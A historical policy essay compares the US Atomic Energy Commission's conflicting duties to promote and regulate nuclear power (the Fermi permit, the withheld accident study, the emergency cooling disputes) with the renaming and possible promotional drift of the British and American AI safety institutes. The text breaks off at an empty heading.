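# The Atomic Energy Commission's dual mandate compared with the renaming of the AI safety institutes

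## What it means to promote and regulate the same technology

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the country's nuclear programme from 1947 to 1975. It made the weapons, paid for much of the early work on reactors and, from 1954, also decided which private companies could build nuclear power plants and on what safety terms. It therefore had a dual mandate to advance a technology and to protect the public from its dangers. Congress ended this arrangement by splitting the AEC into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a separate development agency, which both began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

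In 2023 the British and US governments announced AI safety institutes, small public bodies that test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) for dangerous abilities. Both have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one has changed its name twice since June 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

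Some optimists about AI risk are reassured by how early the AI safety institutes appeared. Congress opened nuclear power to industry in 1954 but did not create a regulator without promotional duties until two decades later, whereas Britain announced its AI institute within a year of ChatGPT's release. How reassuring this is depends on what the institutes become, since the AEC also had safety staff from soon after the 1954 law.

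### From owner to sponsor and licensor

In the United States, atomic energy began as government property. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the AEC title to all fissionable material in the country, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, and made it the "exclusive owner" of every plant able to produce enough for a bomb. The Act also required the agency to conduct and fund research, and let it build bombs with the President's consent, which had to be renewed at least once a year. Companies needed a licence to use atomic energy commercially. The AEC could issue one only after reporting on the likely social and economic effects and giving Congress ninety days in session to consider the report.

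The law already required the AEC to withhold fissionable material from anyone not equipped to follow its safety standards, and to take it back from anyone who broke them. But there was almost no private industry to regulate, so the agency was mostly setting standards for itself and its contractors.

Buck (1983), in *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*, connects the choice to put all this in one agency with the plan for international control that Bernard Baruch had presented to the United Nations two months before the Act. Under that plan, a multinational corporation would have developed the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The Soviet Union did not back it, but the American law kept the idea of combining development, production and control. Combining them made some sense while the government owned nearly everything.

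The AEC's dual mandate made less sense once private companies entered the nuclear industry. The push to admit them came more from the Cold War than from any shortage of electricity. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes officials who feared that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would pull ahead in civilian nuclear power. One AEC commissioner, Thomas Murray, spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race". The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private firms to own reactors and made the AEC responsible for licensing them, although the government kept title to the fuel for another ten years.

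The purpose clause survives in the US Code, under *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. It provides for a programme to encourage "widespread participation in the development and utilization of atomic energy for peaceful purposes", to the extent consistent with national defence and "with the health and safety of the public". Read literally, the clause gives safety priority in any conflict. But it treats safety as a limit on the programme rather than its aim, and Congress let the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency responsible for encouraging atomic energy, decide where that limit lay.

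The licensing sections that Congress passed, reprinted in *Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and Amendments* (Udell, 1976), gave the AEC real power. Nobody outside the government's own programme could build or own a reactor without a licence, and the AEC had to refuse a commercial licence to anyone whose activities would, in its opinion, harm public health and safety. However, commercial licences were available only for types of reactor that the AEC had found in writing to be of "practical value", a condition Congress dropped in December 1970. Until the AEC made that finding, a power company had to apply under section 104(b), which covered facilities meant to demonstrate practical value. For these facilities, Congress ordered the AEC to impose the "minimum amount" of regulation that would let it meet its safety and security duties, and to give priority to projects likely to bring major advances for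 industry.

A utility dealt with the AEC as both sponsor and licensor. As sponsor, the agency announced a Power Demonstration Reactor Program in January 1955, offering work in its own laboratories, money for the companies' research and seven years' free use of government fuel. By August, five companies or consortia had announced plans for plants, three of them through the programme. As licensor, the AEC first gave a construction permit, on "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run at its site without undue risk, and then an operating licence once the finished plant met its requirements. AEC staff and a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed each application, but the commissioners made the final decision. They could leave safety questions unresolved until the operating licence, when the company had already spent its money on the plant.

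The commissioners knew that one bad accident could wreck the industry, so even a pure promoter had reason to care about safety. They also worried about regulating too much. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby feared that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". It was hard to tell which rules were necessary, because few power reactors had run and engineers were unsure how well steel would hold up inside them. C. Rogers McCullough, who chaired the safeguards committee, told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". A sponsor's hopes can influence such a judgement even if nobody lies or breaks a rule.

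Congressional oversight did little to slow the AEC either, because the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted reactors built faster. In 1956 two of the committee's Democratic members, Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, proposed that the AEC build six pilot plants itself. The bill failed narrowly, but the pressure to build faster continued.

Walker and Wellock conclude that the AEC's functions (they count weapons as a third) "proved to be incompatible" in a single agency, and that putting weapons and promotion first damaged the AEC's credibility on safety. They wrote as historians of the NRC, which was created because of that same judgment. But according to the NRC's *Our History*, by 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted promotion and regulation in different agencies, which institutional self-interest does not explain.

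### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute owns no plants and grants no licences. The British government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute three jobs: testing advanced models, researching safety and better tests, and passing information between governments, companies and the public. The early tests were to cover whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a chemical weapon, what social harms it might cause, how easily people could break its safeguards, and whether it could deceive its operators or copy itself. According to the paper, the institute is "not a regulator", will not declare any system safe and takes no responsibility for decisions to release one.

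The US government put its institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, which writes guidance and standards but does not regulate. NIST's page *Super intelligence*, as revised in September 2026, describes the agency's AI work as research and development, testing, writing guidelines and standards, and spreading good practice. Neither government gave its institute the power to license a model or forbid its release. Even the framework that the White House settled in August 2026 for testing models' hacking abilities is voluntary, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

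Promotion played some part from the start. In the institute's founding paper, the British government expected safer AI to "pave the way for increased adoption." Yet it kept the more plainly promotional work out of the institute. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reports that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept the jobs of finding new uses for AI in public services and building up British AI capability. The AI Security Institute is part of that same department. Britain therefore began about halfway to structural separation, in which different agencies handle promotion and regulation. It had separate units for promotion and testing, but both were under one minister.

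### Promotional drift and its two near relatives

In this report, promotional drift occurs when a body charged with judging a technology's dangers shifts towards advancing that technology. The shift can show in the body's mandate, priorities or published work. The term is descriptive and is not based on an established theory. It does not imply that every body with both roles will neglect safety, or that drift always has the same cause. A minister can cause it by rewriting a mandate, as can managers who repeatedly postpone awkward safety projects.

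The term "drift" fits the AEC a little awkwardly, because the agency developed nuclear technology before it regulated private industry and had no earlier mission devoted purely to safety. The question for the AEC is whether promotion influenced its safety decisions once it had both jobs. The AI institutes started as testers, so they would drift if they took on promotion or let it affect their tests.

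Deregulation, unlike drift, is the removal of binding rules, as when Congress ended federal control of airline fares and routes through the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. Drift can occur without it. The AEC was writing new safety rules in the same years that it was promoting nuclear power to utilities, and an AI institute with no binding rules to remove can still drift.

An institute narrows to security when its remit shifts from harms in general to threats such as cyberattack and weapons. For example, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, cited national security and the protection of citizens from crime when he renamed the UK institute. A body that narrows in this way may test for weapons risks more rigorously than before while giving up work on, say, bias. That is a loss for people who worry about bias, but it does not mean the body has started promoting AI. In practice, narrowing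 and promotion can be hard to distinguish, since Kyle's statement opened with a plan for AI-led prosperity before turning to security.

### Six signs to look for

Whether a body has drifted toward promotion depends partly on motive, which outsiders cannot see. They can examine the text of its mandate, its legal powers, how it divides money and staff, whom it reports to, what it publishes, and what happens to findings that are unwelcome to promoters.

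The mandate is the easiest of these to check, but also the easiest to overrate. The main questions are whether it treats safety as an aim in its own right or as a limit on another aim, as the 1954 clause does, and whether its wording has changed since the founding. CAISI's name includes "innovation" but not "safety". The name is decent evidence of what the administration wants to be seen to favour, but weak evidence of how the institute's staff test a model.

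Legal power means the power to license, forbid or demand information. A body without it depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models, so it has a reason to stay agreeable even if nobody orders it to. Legal power alone doesn't solve this problem, since the AEC had plenty of it.

Budgets and headcounts are harder to misrepresent than mission statements, but published totals often don't separate safety work from promotion. Buck notes that in 1966 the AEC's budget was for the first time split about equally between weapons and peaceful uses. That is a sign that civilian work was catching up with military work, but it doesn't show how much of the civilian money went to checking whether reactors were safe. A more useful measure is the ratio of people searching for dangers to people promoting the technology, and how that ratio changes over time.

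Changing who regulators report to can make little difference. In 1961 the AEC took its regulatory staff out of the general manager's office and put them under a director who reported directly to the commissioners. Two years later it moved them to offices in another town, but the same commissioners still oversaw both promotion and regulation. CAISI's staff formally belong to the Commerce Department but now also report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story carried as PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). That might give the testers more influence or less independence, depending on what the White House wants from them.

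Outsiders usually notice a change first in what an agency publishes. The same Associated Press story, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also reports that the institute has stopped publishing its research. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that in September the White House had still not released its August testing framework. Outsiders can't easily tell whether officials are withholding results to spare AI companies or because the results would help hackers. A shift from reports on what models do wrong toward reports on how to adopt them would be more informative.

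How an agency treats unwelcome findings deserves the most weight, because that is where its duties to promote and to regulate conflict. The record should show whether the agency published the finding, acted on it, delayed it or suppressed it, and what happened to the people who produced it. This information tends to emerge late, through leaks, hearings or opened archives, so a young institute can appear to have handled findings well only because nobody has seen its files. The AEC faced its first serious test of this kind in 1956, when a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie and the agency's own safeguards committee had reservations.

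## The Fermi reactor permit and the withheld accident study, 1956 to 1973

The applicant was the Power Reactor Development Company, a consortium that Detroit Edison's president, Walker Cisler, had formed to build and run a 100-megawatt plant named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. The site was Lagoona Beach, Michigan, about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC had accepted the project into its demonstration programme in August 1955, so it was already sponsoring the reactor when it had to judge the reactor's safety.

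*Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) describes the Fermi reactor's design as the most technically demanding of the programme's first round. Most reactors use water or another material to slow the neutrons that split uranium atoms. A fast breeder leaves the neutrons fast and surrounds its core with a blanket of uranium-238, which absorbs spare neutrons and turns into plutonium. The reactor can therefore make at least as much fuel as it burns. Liquid sodium carries the heat away very efficiently but can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

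Much of the evidence on how such reactors behave came from EBR-I, a small one in Idaho, and some of it was worrying. Designers want a reactor to have a negative temperature coefficient, meaning that its chain reaction weakens as the core heats up, which tends to damp a surge of power. Under some conditions EBR-I's coefficient was positive. On 29 November 1955 scientists were investigating this by raising the power while cutting the flow of coolant, and they planned to shut the reactor down fast if it got too hot. The operator misunderstood a signal and used a slower shutdown method, and part of the core melted. The whole incident took about two seconds. Analysts later blamed fuel rods that had bowed in the heat.

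### What the safety committee doubted

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reported to the AEC on the Fermi reactor on 6 June 1956. It had found no evidence that the reactor would be unsafe at Lagoona Beach, but it had "insufficient information" to give assurance that the reactor could run there without danger to the public. It doubted that the AEC's research, at its current pace, would provide that information before the company wanted to start the plant in 1959 or 1960.

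The committee wanted an explanation of EBR-I's instability and a clear demonstration that the Fermi design could not have the same problem. It also feared that, in a meltdown, falling fuel might collect and restart the chain reaction with enough force to break open the containment building. If experiments could not settle this, the committee wanted the AEC to turn EBR-II, a larger experimental breeder the agency was planning, into a true prototype of the Fermi plant.

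All the members agreed to the letter, but some were more worried than others. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who led the committee's work on fast reactors, was about 95 per cent confident that the experiments would give the needed assurance. Some colleagues' confidence was as low as 50 per cent. The lack of a prototype bothered Brooks most. He wrote that new technologies always produce surprises, often in "matters of apparently trivial detail", and that experiments that answer known questions may not reveal them.

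Even so, Brooks did not ask the AEC to refuse the permit. He thought the committee should take the most cautious position and leave the commissioners to decide how much risk to accept, given the programme's importance to the country. On that view, the AEC was entitled to go ahead despite the committee's doubts if it weighed them honestly. Letting the public see those doubts would also have helped.

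### The letter and the permit

On 28 June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that he would attend the plant's ground-breaking on 8 August. The AEC had not yet decided whether to allow the plant. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray read the safety committee's conclusions to the same subcommittee to argue for more research money. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, then demanded the full letter. The AEC sent it with a request to keep it "administratively confidential", and Anderson's staff sent it back. Michigan's governor also asked for a copy, and the AEC refused.

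The AEC argued that publishing advice on a pending case would make its advisers less independent and their advice less useful. That argument is reasonable in general, but it did not fit this case, because Harold Price, who ran the licensing staff, had given the company a copy of the letter in mid-June. The AEC was withholding from the state of Michigan a document that the applicant already had. After the commissioners learned this, they released the letter in October and told the Joint Committee that their request for confidentiality had been a mistake.

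By then the permit was two months old. Price's staff had agreed with the safety committee about which problems remained but were more hopeful about solving them, partly because the company had promised in July to carry out many of the tests that the committee wanted. The commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, with Murray against, and issued it on 4 August. Murray asked them to mention the split vote in the press release, but they declined.

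Commissioner Harold Vance told his colleagues that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a construction permit until it was satisfied that a project met reasonable safety requirements. In this case, he said, that might take some time, and waiting "might delay a very important program". He thought the chances of solving the problems were very good, and he insisted that the AEC tell the public plainly that the permit was conditional.

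Vance relaxed the usual standard for this reactor because he wanted the programme to move, an unusually direct example of promotion affecting a safety decision. He still cared about safety, however. A week later the safety committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, told its members that the AEC had not gone against their advice, because it had tied its own breeder research to the project. He called the outcome "temporarily a happy solution".

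### Building first, proving safety later

The AEC defended the permit as provisional because it was only the first of two licensing steps. It argued that experiments and detailed design work would supply the missing evidence before the second step. If they did not, the AEC would refuse the operating licence and the company would lose its money. This approach had a practical case, since reactor designs were changing quickly and engineers could not fully analyse a plant before settling its details.

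Three trade unions, including the United Automobile Workers, challenged the permit on 31 August 1956. They acted partly because they had many members near the site, but also because organised labour wanted the government to have a larger role in nuclear power and Anderson had personally urged the car workers' president, Walter Reuther, to step in. The unions argued that "heavy investment in the reactor" would create irresistible pressure to let it run. The commissioners called this absurd, since the company had known from the start that it was gambling.

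The AEC gave the unions a public hearing, the first on the safety of an American nuclear plant, but let construction continue. In 1957, midway through the hearing, the AEC signed a contract to give the company up to $4.45 million worth of research, advice and training, and to waive its fuel charges for up to five years. The unions' lawyer, Benjamin Sigal, called the agency's dual role "an invitation to schizophrenia". The AEC replied that the contract did not guarantee a licence, but the Joint Committee declined to authorise the money.

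Price had also warned the AEC's consultants that testifying voluntarily might break conflict-of-interest laws. The AEC later narrowed the warning, but too late to help the unions. The agency controlled most work in the field, so few experts wanted to risk their careers by testifying for the unions, and none volunteered.

In May 1959 the AEC upheld its permit. It found "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and run a reactor of this general type safely at the site, but only "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit". An appeals court rejected this qualified finding in June 1960, by two votes to one, holding that a construction permit required the same finding of safety as an operating licence.

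The Supreme Court reversed the lower court by seven votes to two on 12 June 1961. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the majority held that Congress had intended a step-by-step process in the Atomic Energy Act. The AEC had to make a definite finding of safety before a reactor ran, but it could wait until then. It also didn't need "compelling reasons" to allow a reactor near a large city. The justices refused to assume that the AEC would abuse its powers when the company applied to operate, and they did not decide whether the reactor was safe.

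Justice William Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, rejected the majority's reading of the Act in his dissent in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical, Radio & Machine*. The section on construction permits contains no safety test. It requires the AEC to license a finished plant if the builder has followed the permit and the law and nobody shows good cause to refuse. Douglas concluded that the AEC had to settle safety before construction because it would have no later opportunity.

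Douglas also pointed to a 1954 Senate exchange. Hubert Humphrey had proposed an amendment to stop the AEC from issuing a permit before it had completed the licensing review, because he expected money already spent to prejudice the later decision. He withdrew it when Bourke Hickenlooper, who was managing the bill, assured him that a permit and a licence were "equivalent". Douglas wrote that once a company had invested millions, the momentum would favour the company over the public. The AEC would also be inclined to favour the company, he argued, since "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'"

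The ruling made provisional permits lawful, but it left open whether the AEC would ever refuse to license a finished plant. The promised research continued. A reference list in the NRC's archive includes a containment study of the Fermi plant from October 1957 and a letter report from May 1962 on whether a heavy shield plug might jump in an accident. But by the time of the ruling the company had been building the plant for almost five years, and research could not change some earlier choices, such as the plant's distance from Detroit. The reactor first ran in 1963.

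On 5 October 1966, as operators were raising the power, a loose zirconium plate blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. Nobody was hurt, and no dangerous release reached the public. The reactor did not run again until 1970, and it closed for good in 1972. The cause was closer to the trivial details Brooks had warned about than to the instability that had dominated the committee's letter. The AEC deserves some credit, because the damage stayed inside the plant. But a small melt at low power is weak evidence about the severe accident that the committee had wanted the AEC to rule out.

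### What Congress changed in 1957

In August 1956, before the courts had ruled, Anderson and Representative Chet Holifield called for giving the AEC's promotional and regulatory work to separate bodies. The Joint Committee's staff then studied that idea and two milder ones: holding public hearings on every reactor and publishing all safety reports.

AEC officials disliked the milder ideas too. Price expected compulsory hearings to waste time on formalities and thought experts would write less candidly for publication. Commissioner Willard Libby feared that good people would leave the safety committee if their individual positions became public.

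In September 1957 Congress adopted both reforms anyway. It made the safety committee a statutory body, required it to review every application for a power reactor, and ordered the AEC to publish the committee's reports and hold a public hearing on each application. The committee was using the new law within weeks. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (1957), a letter of 5 November about a test reactor near Sandusky, Ohio, cites the amended Act as the basis for its review.

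These changes made it much harder for the AEC to hide another letter like the one on Fermi. But Congress left promotion and regulation in the same agency, and the publication rule covered only the committee's reports. The AEC could still withhold an accident study it ordered from one of its own laboratories.

### Insuring against the worst case

The same 1957 law contained the Price-Anderson provisions on accident insurance. Manufacturers and utilities had told Congress that they could make only limited progress without protection against the cost of a catastrophe. Private insurers offered up to $60 million per plant, more than they had ever offered for any hazard. The law added $500 million of government cover and capped liability at the total, $560 million. If damages exceeded the cap, victims would have to ask Congress for the rest.

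The cap had almost no technical basis. The Joint Committee's staff director, James Ramey, had picked $500 million as the midpoint between zero and a billion. The AEC had at first proposed unlimited cover, partly because its staff saw no realistic way to set a limit and feared that a low one would leave victims without full compensation. On this point the AEC, though it promoted the industry, was more generous to the public than Congress was. But the commissioners wanted a law quickly and stopped arguing for unlimited cover. Holifield dissented from the first version of the bill in 1956. He thought government cover would encourage companies to risk people's lives, and he took the insurers' refusal to provide full cover as a warning.

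Before it acted, the Joint Committee asked the AEC how likely a major accident was and how much harm it could do. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory did the study, which the AEC published in March 1957 as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740. It considers a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, enough for 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity. According to Nuclear Monitor (2007), a newsletter critical of nuclear power, the study assumed a major city thirty miles downwind.

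In the worst of three cases, a large share of the reactor's radioactive material escaped in very unfavourable conditions. The scientists estimated that this could kill up to 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage. The liability cap would have covered 8 per cent of that damage.

The study said far less about the odds of an accident, giving only an educated guess of between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. For a country with a hundred reactors, that would mean a yearly chance between one in a thousand and one in ten million. The range was too wide to be of much use in setting a liability limit or a safety rule. Congress passed the insurance scheme with little debate, and the study had little effect on the result.

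### The update and its disappearance

J. Samuel Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), an official NRC history, traces the study's revision to an almost casual request. Holifield asked at a 1964 hearing whether the AEC would update the Brookhaven figures before it sought an extension of Price-Anderson, which was due to expire in 1967. Ramey, by then an AEC commissioner, said yes. Brookhaven began work that July under a steering committee of AEC officials, led by Clifford Beck, the deputy director of regulation.

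Some officials expected better results this time, since engineers had improved safety systems and containment buildings. But reactors had also grown. Brookhaven modelled one producing 1,000 megawatts of electricity and assumed that the core melted, the safety systems failed and a large hole opened in the containment. Such an accident would contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania and cause about $17 billion in damage. One early estimate put deaths as high as 45,000. The scientists then decided to leave casualties out, because the numbers were so uncertain and bound to cause alarm.

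They also refused to estimate the probability of such an accident, so Beck hired the Planning Research Corporation to try. From records of about 1,500 reactor-years of operation, its analysts concluded with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a catastrophe was no higher than one in 500 per reactor-year. That is close to the standard statistical bound for an event that has not yet happened. If the chance per reactor-year is *p*, the chance of no catastrophe in 1,500 reactor-years is (1 − *p*)^1500, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about one in 500. The true risk could have been thousands of times smaller, but the record was too short to show it.

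The AEC was now in an awkward position. If Brookhaven assumed that the safety systems worked, its study would show little damage to the public and make Price-Anderson look unnecessary, but assuming that they failed would give opponents of nuclear power frightening numbers to quote. Beck suggested publishing a short summary without figures, then putting the detailed calculations in a later report that did not mention insurance. He also showed the drafts to a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade body. Its chairman, Harold Vann, recommended sending Congress a brief statement instead.

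The AEC was considering reactors in cities while telling Congress that the industry still needed protection from catastrophic claims. One commissioner, John Palfrey, was at first concerned about how this would look. He told his colleagues that it amounted to saying that the risk was small enough for large populations to bear but too large for the companies, and that withholding the study would make things worse.

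He lost the argument and went along with the decision. On 18 June 1965 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter, which Holifield had approved in draft. Seaborg wrote that a major accident was now less likely but that its consequences could be "substantially more" than the 1957 study had shown, and that this strengthened the case for renewing Price-Anderson. The letter gave no figures. Congress extended the scheme for ten years.

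Officials then hid the study itself. Ramey persuaded the editors of *Nucleonics*, a trade journal, not to report on it. David Pesonen, who had led a campaign against a planned reactor in California, asked Palfrey for a copy. Palfrey answered that "no new report is in existence or contemplated", which was true only in the sense that the drafts were unfinished.

The AEC's complaint about the numbers was reasonable, because the study assumed that every important barrier failed and gave no odds of that happening. An expert at Oak Ridge, another government laboratory, also objected that Brookhaven had ignored experiments suggesting that a damaged reactor would release less radioactive material. The government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study lends the complaint some support. Its worst case was 3,300 prompt deaths, according to *Rasmussen and the CANDU Reactor* by CCNR, a Canadian anti-nuclear group.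 That is close to the 1957 figure and far below 45,000, but it leaves out later deaths from cancer, and critics attacked the 1975 study's methods too.

The study's weak assumptions were a reason to publish it with its limits explained, as the AEC had done with its 1957 study, and did not justify showing drafts to industry while telling a member of the public that no report existed. The AEC also relied on the study's general conclusion when it asked Congress for the insurance extension, so it evidently thought the work sound enough to use. Walker doubts that secrecy deprived scientists of any vital insight, but it did prevent outsiders from checking the assumptions. The US AI institute's halt to publication has brought that problem back.

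In 1973 critics of nuclear power demanded the papers under the Freedom of Information Act, and the AEC released them. Kenneth Downes, Brookhaven's project leader, had drawn one of their least welcome lessons for the industry in 1965. Asked whether the results meant that nobody should build more reactors, he said no, but that "complete reliance must be placed on engineered safeguards". When the papers came out, the AEC had already spent more than a year in public hearings on whether one of the most important safeguards, emergency core cooling, would work.

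## The hearings on emergency reactor cooling, 1971 to 1973

An emergency core cooling system pumps water into a reactor that has lost its normal supply. Most American nuclear plants use ordinary water, under high pressure, to carry heat away from the core, which consists of thousands of uranium fuel rods in thin metal tubes called cladding. If a large pipe breaks, the water flashes to steam and escapes. Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, a history of the government's reactor test site, explains that losing the water stops the chain reaction, because steam is not dense enough to slow the neutrons. But the radioactive material already in the fuel keeps producing heat as it decays. That heat is a small percentage of a running reactor's output, yet it can melt the fuel.

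The emergency system has to flood or spray the core before it gets too hot. Zirconium, the usual cladding metal, reacts with steam when hot. The reaction gives off hydrogen and more heat, and it makes the cladding brittle. If the cladding then shatters, the core can collapse into a mass that water cannot flow through.

Until the mid-1960s the AEC relied mainly on the containment building, the strong shell around a reactor, to hold in radioactive material after a meltdown. By then utilities were ordering much larger reactors, with so much fuel that a molten core might burn through the floor or burst the building. By the autumn of 1966, according to Walker, the AEC had accepted that containment might fail, so protecting the public depended on keeping the core from melting. Some older plants had "virtually no" emergency cooling, and nobody had tested such a system in a real pipe break.

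An AEC task force led by William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge, reported in October 1967 that existing designs were adequate. It also made the first official public admission that a meltdown could breach containment. Half the task force came from industry, and Ergen and a minority of his colleagues thought many of the report's conclusions were "judgments rather than solid fact". The AEC published the report, unlike the accident study it had withheld two years earlier, but it left the findings out of its press release and withdrew the report's number, which made copies harder to get.

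### Who controlled the safety research

The regulators needed experiments to settle these doubts, but the AEC's Division of Reactor Development and Technology ran them. Its director, Milton Shaw, also led development of the fast breeder, the AEC's top civilian priority. The division's main safety project for water-cooled reactors was the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a 50-megawatt reactor in Idaho in which engineers would break a pipe on purpose to see whether the emergency cooling worked. In 1967 the contractor planned to run the tests with nuclear fuel in 1971 and 1972. By early 1970 the division did not expect the most important ones to begin until late 1974.

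Walker gives several reasons for the delay, and some had nothing to do with promotion. The contractor, Phillips Petroleum, managed the project badly. The AEC changed LOFT's purpose partway through, which meant redesigning the reactor, and Shaw insisted on strict quality standards. The White House was also cutting civilian spending during the Vietnam War. Its Bureau of the Budget asked why safety research should cost more when the AEC was already licensing reactors that it had judged safe. The AEC argued for an increase and got much less than it wanted.

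But the AEC decided how to divide the money it did get. Shaw cut safety research on water-cooled reactors, the kind that utilities were building, to pay for safety research on breeders, and the commissioners supported him. Annual spending on water-cooled reactor safety research fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. The regulators and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards asked for a study of designs that could survive a meltdown if emergency cooling failed, but Shaw's division ignored the regulators' appeals.

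### Water that missed the core

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small tests in support of LOFT. They heated a model core electrically, let its water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the same break. The researchers' company reported "little or no cooling by the emergency coolant".

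The model was a poor copy of a power plant. Its core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a real reactor. It had one cooling loop, while commercial plants had two to four, so emergency water had fewer ways to reach the core. The tests therefore did not show that a real system would fail, and other experiments, including some on core sprays, had gone as expected. But the model tests cast doubt on the computer programs that manufacturers and regulators used to predict how emergency cooling would perform. Those programs had not predicted the result, and nobody had a full-size test to check them against. One scientist on the project was fairly sure that water would reach a real core but said his team could not "quantify the margin of safety".

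Oak Ridge researchers also found problems with the cladding. Manufacturers maintained that it would hold up as long as the core stayed below 2,700°F (about 1,480°C), but the researchers found that it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or after 35 minutes at 1,950°F. Swollen cladding tubes could block the flow of water, and the researchers found that the tubes could swell by more than 100 per cent, whereas industry tests had suggested a maximum of 60 per cent.

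Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, set up a task force under his technical adviser, Stephen Hanauer, and tried to keep the results quiet until the task force reported. Hanauer soon learned that the Idaho team had taken its test model apart and had no money to rebuild it, and that eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT were about to lose their jobs. "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?" he asked. The AEC did not tell even the Joint Committee until two of its members heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho. The *Washington Post* ran the story on its front page on 26 May 1971.

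The next day the safety committee's research subcommittee questioned the regulators and Shaw's staff at O'Hare airport in Chicago. According to the minutes, *Reactor Safety Research Subcommittee Meeting* (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 1971), Hanauer complained that the development division had been "not fully responsive" when he recently needed $100,000 of research money redirected. The money came once the need was beyond doubt. Andrew Pressesky, who ran nuclear safety work for the division, said that the committee for coordinating research with the regulators had not met for a year, and that less than $1 million a year went to direct support of the regulators' work. His division did not feel obliged to maintain a "sufficient" safety programme, and it had told the Bureau of the Budget that safety research spending should fall over time.

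Morris Rosen, one of the regulators, told the same meeting that the computer programs could not predict what would happen if a large pipe broke on the side that feeds cool water to the reactor. He still thought it an acceptable risk to keep existing plants running until LOFT produced results. He was more worried about the turmoil that would follow if those results forced the industry to change its designs.

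### Interim limits

The AEC issued interim criteria in June 1971, before Hanauer's task force had finished. After a pipe break, the calculated temperature of the cladding could not exceed 2,300°F (1,260°C), and no more than 1 per cent of the cladding could react with water or steam. Manufacturers also had to assume that any emergency water injected while the reactor was still emptying would miss the core, as it had in Idaho. To comply, some plants would have to reduce their power, by an estimated 7 or 8 per cent at two reactors in Florida and 2 per cent at Indian Point II, near New York.

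These were real costs, and Shaw thought the criteria too strict. But Walker concludes that the AEC rushed them out mainly for political reasons. It had more than fifty plant applications under review, the Joint Committee was about to hold hearings on licensing delays, and President Nixon had just endorsed the breeder. AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg also worried about "the attitudes of licensing boards", the three-member panels that heard individual cases.

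The criteria reassured those boards only briefly. In July the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology in war, argued in a report that emergency cooling was "likely to fail" and called for a halt to new operating licences. Oak Ridge's safety director, William Cottrell, privately told the AEC that his staff also doubted the 2,300°F limit, and members of Hanauer's own task force disagreed about the computer programs. In December the board for Indian Point II said that it did not know enough about emergency cooling to grant a licence.

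### Calvert Cliffs and a new chairman

The AEC was already under pressure over its environmental reviews. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since January 1970, required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their major decisions. Under the AEC's rules, licensing boards could consider effects other than radiation only if somebody raised them, and could not consider them at all in hearings announced before 4 March 1971. On 23 July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission*, a case about a plant in Maryland, that the AEC had to make its own full assessment whether or not anyone objected. The agency had to rewrite its rules and redo reviews for plants that were well advanced.

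James Schlesinger, an economist from the Bureau of the Budget, succeeded Seaborg the following month and decided not to appeal. In October he told industry groups in Florida that the AEC would serve the public as a referee and would no longer fight the industry's political and commercial battles. Science News ran the headline "We're No Longer Your Protector" (*AEC to Nuclear Industry*, 1971). Schlesinger could change the agency's priorities, but the AEC was still legally required to promote nuclear power. In late November, it opened a formal rulemaking on emergency cooling (*Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*).

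### The hearing

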